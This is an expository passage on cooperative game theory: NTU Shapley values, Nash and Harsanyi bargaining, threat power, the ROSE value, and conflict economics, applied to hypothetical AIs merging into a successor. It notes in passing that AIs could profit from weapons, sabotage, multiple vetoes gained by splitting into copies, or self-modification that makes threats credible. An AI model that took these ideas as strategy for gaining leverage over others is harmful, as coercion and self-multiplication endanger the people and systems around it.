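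A successor given the weights 1 and 2 might not choose (4, 2). The sum x₁ + 2x₂ equals 8 at every point on the line from (0, 4) to (4, 2), so the successor could equally well choose (0, 4), which gives the first party nothing. Weights of 1 and 1.5 failed as comparison weights, but a successor that used them would choose only (4, 2). The weights that justify a division can therefore differ from the weights that make a machine carry it out. This happens at corners and along straight stretches of the frontier. On a smoothly curved frontier, each point has only one set of weights, and that set picks out the point.

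### What the weights measure

With two parties, the procedure gives the same answer as the best-known theory of bargaining. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. In the example this product is 4 × 2 = 8, and no other point on the frontier does better. Suppose the outcome moves slightly along the frontier. At the maximum, the percentage by which one party's gain rises must equal the percentage by which the other's falls. The frontier's slope, meanwhile, says how much of one party's utility buys a unit of the other's, and this is the ratio of the weights. Putting the two together gives

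λ₁(x₁ − d₁) = λ₂(x₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the fallback payoffs. Each party's weight times its gain comes to the same number, here 1 × 4 = 2 × 2. A party's weight is therefore inversely proportional to what it gains from the deal.

The weights depend on the parties' scales, as in the cake example, so they don't measure influence. If the second party doubled all its numbers, the outcome would become (4, 4) and the weights 1 and 1. The weights don't measure influence in the war between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs either. The Nash solution equally divides the 10% that peace saves, giving a 59-41 split with equal weights. The paperclip AI's military advantage raises its fallback but not its weight.

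The weights are easier to understand as prices. Close to any point on a smooth frontier, the parties can trade utility at a nearly constant rate. If Bob loses three units for each extra unit Alice gains, we can invent a currency in which a unit of Alice's utility is worth 3 and a unit of Bob's is worth 1, and use the Shapley value to work out how much of the currency each is owed. In Aumann's example, the rate at the point (5, 1) is one for one. The total is 6 and each party is due 3, so the first party owes the second 2. At (2, 3), a unit of the second party's utility is worth twice as much as a unit of the first's. The total is 8 and each is due 4, so the second party, whose 3 units are worth 6, owes the first 2. Both debts push the outcome towards the corner at (4, 2), where, with prices of 1 and 2, neither party owes the other anything. The solution has to be a point without debts, because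 the currency is imaginary and no debt could be paid in it.

Aumann also compares the weights to market prices. In Hart's (1994) similar description, the method assumes that the weights make the parties' utilities comparable, then requires them to be the right weights at the resulting solution. The result doesn't change when a party rescales its utility, because its weight adjusts to cancel the change. Theories of fairness usually assume comparisons between people, but this method derives them, and *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988), the reprint of Shapley's paper, calls them a derived concept and not a basic one.

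### Three numbers for one party

The quantities can differ widely when the merging parties have differently shaped utilities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies agents who are too far apart to communicate but may still have reasons to cooperate, gives an example. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit anyone spends on Alice's goals gives her a utility of 1. Bob's goals have diminishing returns in each place, so spending s units on them in one place gives him √(2s). If each agent spends everything on its own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. They can do better, because the first few units Alice spends on Bob's goals are worth a lot to him.

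Treutlein proves that to reach the Pareto frontier, Alice and Bob must both maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice has a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of w, the best policy is to spend w²/2 units on Bob's goals in each place. Bob gets 2w, and Alice gets 15 − w². With equal weights, Alice gets 14 and Bob gets only 2, which is less than he would get alone. Any w between about 1.58 and 2.24 leaves both better off. The Nash solution, which for two parties is also the outcome of Shapley's procedure, corresponds to w ≈ 1.92 and gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.84.

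At that outcome Bob has supplied 33% of the resources, 25% of all resources go to his goals, and his weight is 66%. If he doubled his utility numbers, the same policy would require a weight of 49%. These figures are all correct, but someone told only that Bob had "two thirds of the weight" would probably misunderstand the deal.

The equal-weights result is one case of a wider problem. Some people have proposed putting all the parties' utilities on a common scale in advance, for example by giving them equal variance, and then adding them up. Treutlein argues against this because it can leave some parties worse off than they would be without a deal. Choosing the outcome first and then working out its weights avoids this, because the parties can rule out any outcome that one of them would refuse.

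### Aumann's axioms

Shapley's procedure looks arbitrary when described as a list of steps, and Aumann set out to justify it in the way that Shapley had justified the original value. Aumann's conditions concern only the payoffs, and comparison weights don't appear in them. The important ones are:

- The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- If a project succeeds only when every member of some group takes part, and its proceeds are freely divisible, the group's members split them equally.
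- Rescaling a party's utility makes no real difference.
- If two games have values that add up to an efficient outcome of the combined game, that outcome is a value of the combined game.
- Removing options that the parties didn't choose leaves their choice acceptable.

Aumann proves that, when the frontier is smooth, only Shapley's procedure satisfies these conditions along with two technical ones. Without smoothness, the fourth condition can fail. For example, the two-party game above can be combined with a second game in which the parties can only transfer utility to each other one for one. In the combined game they can divide a total of 6 as they like, so the value is (3, 3), but the separate values add up to (4, 2), which is also efficient.

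The last condition is the one critics dislike, since the options a party could have had might reasonably affect what it gets. Aumann defends it with a story about a committee that chose one of three candidates as a speaker. When Aumann remembered that one of the losing candidates couldn't have come anyway and suggested reopening the discussion, the others, all eminent theorists, thought this was a joke. The story concerns a vote on a speaker, though, and not a division of gains. Aumann also shows that little changes without the condition, because any rule that satisfies the others can select only from the outcomes that Shapley's procedure allows.

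There may be several such outcomes, each with its own comparison weights, and in unusual games there may be none. Aumann isn't troubled by having several, and compares this to civil law, where more than one statute can apply to a case and a judge has to choose. But AIs that want to build a successor have no judge, so they would have to bargain over which of these outcomes to adopt. Aumann also calls the value a "reasonable compromise" and deliberately avoids the word "fair". The axioms therefore give less support than they might seem to for the claim that parties deserve these payoffs.

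### A party nobody needs

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, had already argued that the procedure gives highly counter-intuitive results in some games, and that an older solution of Harsanyi's does too. A game of the kind Roth used has three parties, none of which can get anything alone. Parties 1 and 2 can make a deal that gives each of them 0.5. Either can instead make a deal with party 3, getting 0.2 while party 3 gets 0.8. All three together can only choose one of these deals or draw lots among them.

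Parties 1 and 2 like their own deal best and don't need party 3 for it, so one would expect them to take 0.5 each. But Shapley's procedure gives all three parties 1/3. With equal weights, every pair has a total of 1, and so do all three together, so the parties look interchangeable. A lottery can deliver 1/3 each, with a 7/12 chance of the deal between parties 1 and 2 and a 5/24 chance of each of the other two deals. The problem is in the second step, which counts the deal between parties 1 and 3 as worth 1, as though party 3 could pass some of its 0.8 to party 1, which it can't. The invented currency gives the right exchange rate for small changes near the final outcome, but the procedure also uses it inside smaller coalitions, where no such exchange is possible.

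The result has some merit if a deal with party 3 is worth 0.49 to the others instead of 0.2. Party 1 would then lose very little by accepting the deal, and might do so for fear that party 2 would accept first and leave it with nothing. So party 3 would have real leverage. But the procedure gives party 3 the same 1/3 whether its deals are worth 0.49, 0.2 or nearly nothing to the others, and that share is hard to defend when they are worth nearly nothing.

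Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, replied that cooperative solution concepts often cause such difficulties, and that the best remedy is to model the bargaining itself as a game of separate moves. Aumann (1985) responded to the examples at length in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, and Roth (1986) and Aumann (1986) each wrote once more under the same title. Hart, surveying the field in 1990, thought the truth lay "somewhere in between".

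Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, seems to have made the most useful contribution. He worked out what Harsanyi's solution gives in the disputed examples and found that the difficulties "disappear". Harsanyi's solution also uses comparison weights, but it requires every coalition to split its weighted gains equally, using payoffs it can deliver. In the game above, parties 1 and 2 get 0.5 each from their deal. A deal with party 3 counts for only 0.2 each, because the other party can't get more than that and party 3 may not get more than the other party. These add up to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, or 1.8 in total. All three together have only 1 to divide, so each gives back the same amount, leaving them with about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13. If party 3's deals were worth nothing to the others, it would get nothing, and as their worth to the others rises towards 0.5, its payoff rises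 towards 1/3.

Harsanyi's solution is harder to calculate than Shapley's. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that Shapley's version began as a simplification of Harsanyi's and has received more attention. Salamanca extends Harsanyi's solution to parties with private information and finds that it may not exist in that setting. This problem would matter less for AIs that can inspect one another before they merge.

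### Payment for being easy to please

A second example, by the economist Wayne Shafer, bears more directly on whether comparison weights reward contribution. Party 1 owns one unit of apples and party 2 owns one unit of oranges. Both want the two fruits in equal amounts, and in the simplest version neither benefits from one fruit alone. Party 3 owns nothing and is happy with any mixture. Its utility is half the total amount of fruit it eats.

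Under equal weights, parties 1 and 2 together are worth 1, with or without party 3. But parties 1 and 3 together are worth 1/2, because party 3 can enjoy apples that are useless to party 1 alone. Party 3 therefore adds 1/2 whenever it arrives second, which happens in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/6. It gets a sixth of all the fruit, and the owners get 5/12 each, though they could have had 1/2 each by leaving it out.

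Party 3 has supplied no apples, no oranges and no work. It earns its sixth by being easy to please, since in step 2 a party's own enjoyment counts towards the worth of any coalition it joins. A merger that used this rule would credit an AI with cheap tastes for having them. Someone who thinks weight should follow contribution probably had chips and factories in mind. (In Harsanyi's solution party 3 gets nothing here, because party 1 gains nothing from a deal with it and the two must gain equally.)

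A low weight can also sustain itself by reducing a party's measured contribution. Scafuri and Yannelis (1984), in *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations*, add a fourth party identical to party 3 and give it a lower weight. Suppose parties 1 and 2 each get 1/4 from a unit of one fruit alone, the first three parties keep weights of 1, and party 4 has a weight of 0.4. Party 4's enjoyment of a unit of apples then counts for 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. That is less than the 0.25 the apples' owner would get from them, so party 4 adds nothing to any coalition and gets nothing. Party 3, with its weight of 1, adds 1/4 when it arrives second and gets 1/12. Parties 3 and 4 have the same tastes and property but receive different amounts, and the outcome still passes every test in Shapley's procedure.

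Scafuri and Yannelis took this as evidence against reading the weights as meaningful comparisons of utility. They point out that the Nash solution, ordinary market prices and the Shapley value with transferable utility all treat identical parties alike. Aumann replied in *Value, Symmetry, and Equal Treatment* (1987). The example is a serious problem for deriving weights from contribution, because it shows that the reasoning is circular. A party with a low weight contributes little in weighted terms, so it receives little, and the low weight then appears to be correct. Merging AIs could agree to consider only outcomes that treat identical parties alike, but they would be adding that requirement themselves.

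### Caring more about the outcome

All these methods adjust the weights so that the parties' scales don't matter. Suppose instead that someone could compare how much two AIs care about the same thing. The AIs are dividing a resource, and if they don't reach a deal, each gets a quarter of it and the rest is wasted. The second AI's utility is the logarithm of its share. The first AI's utility is α times the logarithm of its own share, where α is how many times as much it cares as the second.

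The Shapley value gives two parties on a common scale equal gains, which now works against the AI that cares more. If α is 2, each unit of the resource counts double for that AI, so it needs a smaller increase in its share to match the other's gain. A hard bargainer would say that this AI gives way because it has more to lose if the talks fail. Maximising the plain sum of the two utilities, as Harsanyi's aggregation theorem might suggest if the weights are equal, favours the AI that cares more, because each unit adds more to the sum when that AI gets it. The Nash solution does not depend on α.

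| How much more the first AI cares (α) | Its share under equal gains | Its share under the Nash solution | Its share under an unweighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 39% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 32% | 50% | 80% |

The parties can still build a successor that delivers any of these divisions. For the equal-gains split at α = 2, the successor must give the AI that cares more a weight of about 24%. Someone looking only at the weights might conclude that this AI had contributed about a quarter of the total, although the two AIs entered the merger with identical positions.

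## Does the Shapley value reward contribution or the power to do harm?

The Shapley formula averages a party's marginal contributions, which depend entirely on the worths of the coalitions. In the energy merger those worths were easy to state because A, B and C couldn't affect one another's output. But when AIs own weapons or can break into each other's data centers, what a group of them can secure by itself depends on what the others do to it. To calculate Shapley values then, we have to assume something about how outsiders behave, and the assumption can change who is rewarded and for what.

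### One merger, three answers

Suppose two AIs, A and B, could get 30 and 70 units of energy a year separately, and 120 if they merged. Only A has a weapon. If A attacked, it would end up with 20 units and B with 30, so A would lose 10 units and B would lose 40.

One option is to leave the weapon out. A's worth is then 30 and B's is 70. The merger creates a surplus of 20, which they split equally, so A receives 40 and B receives 80.

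John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined the worth of a coalition as the largest total its members can guarantee, even if everyone outside tries to hurt them. A can guarantee 30, because B can't harm it. B can guarantee only 30, because A might attack. The surplus is now 60, and each party receives its guaranteed 30 plus half the surplus, for a total of 60.

This calculation combines two events that cannot both happen. A's fallback of 30 assumes peace, while B's fallback of 30 assumes that A has attacked, which would leave A with 20. Harsanyi's definition uses the same event for both fallbacks, and A chooses the one that puts it furthest ahead of B, or least far behind. A trails by 40 in peace and by 10 after an attack, so its best threat is to attack. The fallbacks are then 20 for A and 30 for B, the surplus is 70, and A receives 55.

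| How the worths treat the attack | A's fallback | B's fallback | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They leave it out | 30 | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| They count it but ignore its cost to A | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| They count it and its cost to A | 20 | 30 | 55 | 65 |

If both AIs' utilities were logarithmic in energy, A's weight in the merged objective would be 33%, 50% or 46%, depending on the row. A contributes 30 units in every row, and the extra 15 or 20 units come from the weapon.

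If an attack would make the attacker lose c and the victim lose D, the threat of it adds D/2 to the attacker's payment under von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition and (D − c)/2 under Harsanyi's. Threatening an attack that would hurt the attacker more than the victim is therefore useless under Harsanyi's definition, but under von Neumann and Morgenstern's it adds as much as threatening one that does the same damage without hurting the attacker.

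### Harsanyi's correction

Von Neumann and Morgenstern questioned whether their own definition overlooks moves that are good for both sides (quoted in Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021, *Cooperative strategic games*). Shapley also saw the problem in 1953, and wrote that worths calculated this way don't separate threats that hurt only the victim from threats that hurt both parties.

The repair came from John Nash's work on bargaining, also from 1953. In Nash's model, each of two parties announces what it will do if the talks fail. The parties then maximise their total and split the gain over that fallback equally. If the total is s and the fallback payoffs are π₁ and π₂, party 1 ends up with

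π₁ + ½(s − π₁ − π₂) = ½s + ½(π₁ − π₂).

Only the difference between the fallback payoffs matters. Party 1 wants to make it as large as possible and party 2 as small as possible, so they are playing a zero-sum game. Von Neumann proved that every such game has a value, δ. Party 1 can guarantee a difference of at least δ, and party 2 can hold it to at most δ. The parties therefore get ½s + ½δ and ½s − ½δ. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, extended the idea to any number of parties.

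Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate the difference with a small game. Player 1 can cooperate or wreck the deal. If it cooperates, the players get either 1 and 5 or 2 and 4, depending on what player 2 does. If it wrecks the deal, both get 0. Player 1 can guarantee itself 1 and player 2 can guarantee itself nothing, so under von Neumann and Morgenstern's worths, player 1 gets 3.5 and player 2 gets 2.5. Under Harsanyi's definition, player 1 tries to maximize its lead over player 2. It would trail by at least 2 if it cooperated and tie if it wrecked the deal, so δ is 0 and each player gets 3.

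Now suppose that when player 1 wrecks the deal, player 2 can respond in a way that leaves player 1 with −1 and itself with 0. The players can still guarantee themselves 1 and 0, so the first method still gives 3.5 and 2.5. Harsanyi's method gives 2.5 and 3.5, because player 1 can now do no better than finish 1 behind player 2. If the players were simply competing, player 1 would cooperate rather than wreck the deal, and player 2 would choose the outcome that gives them 1 and 5. Yet under Harsanyi's method, the threat to wreck the deal raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 3 in the first version of the game and to 2.5 in the second.

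*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives a game that looks symmetrical. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 chooses the column. In the first row, the players get either 2 and 1 or −1 and −2, and in the second they get either −2 and −1 or 1 and 2. Each player can guarantee 0, so using von Neumann and Morgenstern's worths splits the best total of 3 equally. However, player 1 finishes one ahead of player 2 whenever it chooses the first row, so Harsanyi's method gives it 2 and player 2 only 1. Player 1 contributes no more than player 2 but gets twice as much because it controls which of them comes out ahead.

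Their example of two colluding firms is closer to economic life. Both firms sell the same product, and the first makes it more cheaply. Suppose the first would earn 100 as a monopolist and the second would earn 60. If they collude, the first firm should make everything, for a profit of 100. Either firm can flood the market and reduce the other's profit to nothing, so under the older definition neither can guarantee itself any profit alone, and they split the 100 equally. Harsanyi's method takes into account that flooding the market costs the second firm more, and gives 70 to the first firm and 30 to the second. This seems more sensible, but the first firm is still paying the second 30 to make nothing and stay out of the market.

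There is a little experimental evidence for Harsanyi's version. Sakurai (1990), in *Modeling Strategic Threats*, compared the two definitions and found that Harsanyi's definition predicted outcomes significantly more accurately. This supports counting what a party would lose by carrying out its threat, if we count threats at all, but it doesn't show whether merging parties ought to count them.

### Threat power with many parties

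Harsanyi's procedure was complicated for more than two parties. Roger Myerson's *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978) instead has every group of parties pick a joint threat, and finds a settlement closely related to the Shapley value. Kohlberg and Neyman's 2021 paper greatly simplifies the calculation.

The threat power of a coalition S, written δ(S), is the largest lead in total payoff that S can guarantee over everyone outside it when the outsiders act together against it. The threat power of all the parties together is the largest total they can produce. For each coalition size from one to n, the threat powers of the coalitions that include party i are averaged. Party i's payment is the average of those n numbers.

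In the original energy merger, C alone would trail A and B together by 10. C would lead by 4 with A on its side (6 against 2) and trail by 2 with B (2 against 4), an average lead of 1. All three together have 12. C's payment is the average of these three figures, (−10 + 1 + 12)/3 = 1, which equals its Shapley value.

Now suppose C finds a way to destroy 2 units of its opponents' energy at no cost to itself. Alone, it trails by 8 instead of 10. Paired with A it leads by 6, and paired with B it ties, for an average lead of 3. C's payment rises from 1 to (−8 + 3 + 12)/3 = 2⅓, although it adds no more energy to the merger than before. A's payment falls from 7 to 6⅓ and B's from 4 to 3⅓.

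Such a device is also worth more when there are more parties. With n parties, its owner collects (n − 1)/n of the damage it could do, which is half with two parties and two thirds with three. This is because the device improves the owner's position in coalitions of every size except the largest, which has no outsiders to threaten.

Kohlberg and Neyman prove that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. Three of them are close to Shapley's efficiency, symmetry and additivity. The other two matter more for the question of harm:

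- Null player: a player who always gets 0, and whose actions never affect anyone's payoff, receives nothing.
- Balanced threats: if every coalition's threat power is 0, including that of all the players together, everyone receives 0.

Kohlberg and Neyman's null-player axiom is narrower than Shapley's. Shapley's covers any party that adds nothing to any coalition, but theirs also requires the party to be harmless. A party that produces nothing but can stop others from producing is not null in their sense, so their axiom leaves room for giving it a share.

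The axiom of balanced threats is new, and the proof depends on it. Suppose two games give every coalition the same threat power. Kohlberg and Neyman construct a third game whose threat powers cancel those of either one. When the players play the third game alongside either of the first two, all threat powers are 0, so by the axiom everyone's total payment is 0. By additivity, each player's payment must then be the same in the first two games. Payments therefore depend only on threat powers, and the proof only has to settle them in a few simple games from which one can build any list of threat powers. *Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) had already shown that Shapley's axioms work for such lists.

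Each axiom is necessary. If we drop the null-player axiom, the players could divide everything equally. If we drop balanced threats, the Shapley value calculated from von Neumann and Morgenstern's worths also qualifies. Together, the five axioms imply that no player gets less than it could guarantee alone.

The rule still pays for useful contributions. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, firm 1 earns 4 from an add-on product if it picks the same technology as firm 2 and the market favours that technology, which happens half the time. Firm 2 earns nothing, but it can halve firm 1's expected profit by choosing its technology at random. The expected total is 2, of which firm 1 gets 1.5 and firm 2 gets 0.5. A third firm that knows which technology the market will favour raises the total to 4. Firm 1 then gets 2, the third firm gets 1 for its knowledge, and firm 2 gets 1 for not disrupting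 firm 1. If a fourth firm has the same knowledge, the two informed firms get only ⅓ each and firm 2 gets 1⅓. Competition reduces what the informed firms can charge for their contribution, while firm 2's threat is worth more because there is more output to disrupt.

A party can lose out under this rule even if it never does anything. In one three-player game, all three players always receive equal payoffs, players 1 and 2 have to coordinate to produce a total of 6, and player 3 has no choices to make. Without player 3, the other two would get 2 each. With player 3, they get 2 2⁄9 each and player 3 gets 1 5⁄9, because player 3 pays them not to spoil an outcome that they also want.

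### A regulator who produces nothing

Kohlberg and Neyman's clearest example of reward without production is a regulator who must approve or reject all the projects of n firms, each worth 1. The regulator earns nothing either way, but if n is large, its share is about a quarter of the total output.

To see why, suppose the regulator is in a coalition with a fraction x of the firms. If it approves the projects, its side gets x and the other side gets 1 − x, for a lead of 2x − 1. If it rejects them, both sides get 0. It should therefore approve only if its side has more than half of the firms, so its coalition's threat power is the larger of 2x − 1 and 0. The average of this threat power over x from 0 to 1 is ¼.

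Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition would give the regulator half. It assumes that a coalition can secure all of its firms' output if it includes the regulator, and nothing otherwise. In Harsanyi's version, rejection also destroys the projects of the regulator's own partners, which weakens the threat.

The regulator's share depends heavily on how precisely it can use its power. If it can approve or reject each project separately, it can punish outsiders without harming its partners, and it gets half of the total. If it can approve only one of n equally good projects, it gets n/(n + 1) of that project's profit, or 90% with nine applicants, because the applicants compete for its approval. An AI that could shut down particular data centers could therefore claim more than one that could only shut down the whole grid.

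The number of regulators also matters:

| Who must approve | Combined payment of the regulators |
|---|---|
| One regulator | 25% of output |
| Both of two regulators | about 42% |
| Either of two regulators | about 8% |
| All of ten regulators | about 82% |

If very many regulators must all approve, together they get practically everything. The firms do all the work in every row, so the increase from 25% to 82% doesn't reflect any extra contribution. A merger in which ten AIs each hold a veto would have the same problem, and an AI that can divide itself would have a reason to do so to get several vetoes under different names. Where one approval is enough, an additional regulator weakens the others' position, just as an additional right glove weakens the position of those who already hold one.

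The prospect of punishment for carrying out a threat is an effective remedy. In their 2017 paper, Kohlberg and Neyman suppose that a regulator who rejects the projects expects a punishment equal to a fraction c of the lost output. This multiplies its payment by (1 − c)², so an expected punishment of half the lost output cuts its share from 25% to just over 6%. The regulator approves the projects in the end, so the punishment never has to take place, but the people dividing the gains must find it credible.

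To reward the regulator only for what it contributes and not for threats, we have to decide whether rejecting a project is a threat. If projects are allowed unless someone forbids them, the regulator adds nothing and gets 0. If they are forbidden unless someone permits them, its approval adds the whole output, and its Shapley value is half. The firms and the regulator have the same options and payoffs under both descriptions, so we need the law, or some other view about who is entitled to what, to determine which one is right.

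### When the definitions agree

Kohlberg and Neyman prove that the two definitions give the same payments in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In those games, a coalition that maximises its own payoff also minimises its opponents' total payoff.

The versions also agree in pure-exchange economies, where each agent owns some goods, can trade with anyone and cares only about what it ends up with. A coalition can refuse to trade with outsiders, but it can't damage what they already own. Its best threat is to trade only among its own members, which is also what it would do for its own benefit. The original energy merger worked the same way, before C learned to destroy other parties' energy. The versions no longer agree in exchange economies with taxes or voting, presumably because some agents can then take what others own.

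Even without sabotage, we can read the Shapley value as a balance of threats to leave. In the original energy merger, if B left, A would get 5 instead of 7, and if A left, B would get 2 instead of 4, so each would lose 2 units. Similarly, A and C would each lose 1 unit if the other left, and B and C would lose nothing. Myerson showed in 1980 that the Shapley value is the only division of the whole total that makes these losses equal within every pair.

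McQuillin and Sugden (*Balanced externalities and the Shapley value*, 2018) prove a similar result about a party that hands its resources to someone else before leaving. In the glove game, if one right-glove owner gives its glove to the other, the left-glove owner's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the left-glove owner instead gives its glove to one of the right-glove owners, the other's share falls from 1/6 to 0, so both losses are 1/6. They derive the Shapley value for any number of parties from this kind of balance and the requirement that two parties split their surplus equally. They argue that Shapley always meant fairness in this sense, since he and Martin Shubik wrote in 1969 that the value takes account of a person's "bargaining position".

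If this is right, the Shapley value reflected bargaining power from the start. But a party that leaves takes away at most what its cooperation would have added, while a party that attacks can take away what the others would have had if it had never existed. Someone could consistently think that AIs should be rewarded for the leverage they get from being able to leave, but not from being able to attack.

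### Paying for weapons

A rule that counts threats also gives parties a reason to develop new ones. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor, makes this objection to the coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive"). Adam Kalai, a computer scientist, and Ehud Kalai, a game theorist, proposed the coco value in 2013, and for two parties it gives the same answer as Harsanyi's method. If you gain access to an action that makes no difference to you but that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule entitles you to $500 for not using it. Diffractor's example is a curse from the Harry Potter books that causes unbearable pain. Under the rule, its inventor collects money from everyone who fears it, without having to cast it.

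The incentive is wasteful as well as unpleasant. Suppose neither party in the merger of 30 and 70 starts with a weapon, but each can use 5 units of energy to build one that would destroy 20 units of the other's energy with no further energy use.

| | B builds no weapon | B builds a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds no weapon** | 40 and 80 | 30 and 85 |
| **A builds a weapon** | 45 and 70 | 35 and 75 |

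Each party gains 5 units by building a weapon, whatever the other does. So both build one, the weapons cancel out, and each party ends up 5 units worse off than if neither had built one. If the rule ignored weapons, neither would have a reason to build one for the negotiations.

Only one rule satisfies all of Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms, so a rule that resists threats has to violate at least one of them. Diffractor instead blames one of the Kalais' axioms, under which having more options never hurts a player. The game of Chicken is a counterexample. Two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If your car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If someone then installs one, your opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, and you are worse off. Diffractor argues that a party might reasonably pay someone who could do nothing but harm, as one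 might pay to avoid a natural disaster, and still refuse to pay someone who chose to do harm in order to get the money.

One good reply comes from a commenter on Diffractor's post, who argues that extreme threats aren't irrational. Under some decision theories, an agent should choose a whole policy in advance and then stick to it. Such an agent may well choose "attack if the talks fail", because having this policy gets it more when the talks succeed. If the talks failed, it really would attack, even though it would lose by doing so at that point. Merging AIs that can read each other's code could confirm that the policy was genuine.

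The other reply is that parties who could walk away from a rule must find it acceptable. In the merger of 30 and 70, an armed A that really would attack has little reason to accept 40 units if it expects B to agree to 55 once B believes the threat. A commenter suggests that the fallback should be whatever happens when bargaining breaks down. This is sensible, but if the parties always reach agreement, nobody observes a breakdown. The commenter therefore proposes assuming that talks sometimes fail and using the results of those failures.

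### Can a rule resist threats?

Diffractor's first proposal is to use an equilibrium as the fallback, meaning a pair of actions in which each party does what is best for itself given what the other does. In the merger of 30 and 70, A loses 10 units by attacking, so attacking isn't part of an equilibrium. The fallback is peace, and A gets 40.

This rule still rewards theft that profits the attacker, though not attacks that only do damage. If A could steal energy from B, so that an attack left A with 35 and B with 30, attacking would be an equilibrium and A would receive 62.5.

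Diffractor points out two unsolved problems:

- A game can have many equilibria, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. Chicken has one in which the first driver swerves and one in which the second does, and each driver would propose the equilibrium that suits it.
- With more than two parties, it isn't clear what a coalition's worth should be. The outsiders could act as a single opponent or as separate individuals, and they might fight one another.

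Agents could also change their preferences before they start to bargain, as a commenter notes. Suppose A modifies itself to enjoy attacking B as much as it would enjoy 11 extra units of energy. After an attack, A would feel as if it had 31 units, more than the 30 it gets in peace, so attacking becomes an equilibrium. A then receives 60.5 units under Harsanyi's rule, up from 55 without the modification. The commenter doesn't think this is a very strong objection, since none of these rules reward agents for reporting their preferences honestly. The problem seems more serious for AIs than for humans, who can't easily make themselves spiteful on purpose.

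Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two parties, one goes first and commits to an action. The other would respond with whatever is best for itself, so the first party pays it just enough to do whatever maximises their total payoff instead. The second party ends up with what its best response would have given it, and the first party keeps the rest. Each party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets from going first and from going second.

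If A goes first in the merger, B can leave with 70, so A gets 50. If B goes first, A can leave with 30, so A gets 30. A's average is 40, and the weapon doesn't change this. If A commits to attacking whatever B does, the total is only 50 and B gets 30 of it, so A gets 20 from going first instead of 50.

The ROSE value is vulnerable to conditional threats. Suppose A can commit to attacking only if B refuses its terms. B's best alternative to accepting is then 30, so A gets 90 when it goes first and still gets 30 when B does, an average of 60. This is more than A gets under Harsanyi's rule, because A loses nothing from an attack it never carries out. Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still work, and reports finding another candidate that handles them but needs more work.

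Diffractor proved that only the ROSE value satisfies a short list of axioms, but the proof covers only the case of two parties, one of which can do nothing except pay. The first extension to larger groups sometimes gave a party less than it could secure alone, and Diffractor had to replace it. When the parties have no common currency, as with paperclips and thumbtacks, there can be several ROSE solutions, and no one has proved that one always exists.

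The main difficulty for a theory of contribution is that the ROSE value never gives a party more than the highest payoff it could get in the original game, however much it helps others. One reader gives the example of a baker who has made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker doesn't care which, so the ROSE value gives the baker about a penny, and the customer keeps the rest of the loaf's value. Harsanyi's rule would split the value equally, but it would also give half of a project's value to a regulator who can approve or reject it for a single firm. Both the baker and the regulator choose between an outcome that benefits someone else and one that benefits nobody. Any rule that depends only on the players' options and payoffs must therefore treat them alike, so it can't reward the baker for making the bread without also rewarding the regulator for approving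 the project.

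## Do the parties that produce the most also hold the most power?

In the simplest economic models of conflict, the more productive party has less power, so it matters whether the weights in a merger follow contribution or power. These models, unlike most of economics, let a party take what others make as well as make things itself, and whatever it spends on weapons it can't spend on production.

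### Arming and producing

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out the standard model. Two parties each divide their resources between arms and production, and everything they produce goes into a common pool. Nobody enforces property rights, so the split of the pool depends on their arms. In the simplest version, a party with a third of the arms gets a third of the pool, or a one-third chance of winning all of it.

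Suppose two AIs, X and Y, each have 12 units of resources. X can make 4 units of energy from each unit, and Y can make only 1. If their property were secure, X would make and keep 48 units of energy and Y would make and keep 12, an 80-20 split. Without that security, both have a reason to arm, but Y gives up less output by doing so. Each unit of resources Y diverts from production reduces their combined output by 1 unit of energy, compared with 4 for X.

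X ends up with 5 units of arms and Y with 10. X uses its other 7 units to make 28 units of energy, and Y uses its other 2 to make 2. X has a third of the arms, so it gets 10 of the 30 units in the pool, and Y gets 20. X makes 93% of the output and receives 33% of it.

To see where these numbers come from, call the two amounts of arms x and y, the pool P, and the productivities a and b. X's share is x/(x + y), and a little more arming raises it at a rate of y/(x + y)². X stops arming when the energy it gains this way equals its share of the energy it fails to make. The same goes for Y:

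yP/(x + y)² = a × x/(x + y)

xP/(x + y)² = b × y/(x + y)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives y/x = ax/(by), so (y/x)² = a/b. Each party's share is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of its productivity. A party four times as productive as its rival gets half as much, or one third of the total, and a party nine times as productive gets a quarter of the total.

Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that, in general, an agent's power falls as its resources rise, if we value the resources at their marginal productivity. Skaperdas also found that the two sides can cooperate without fighting while one dominates the other.

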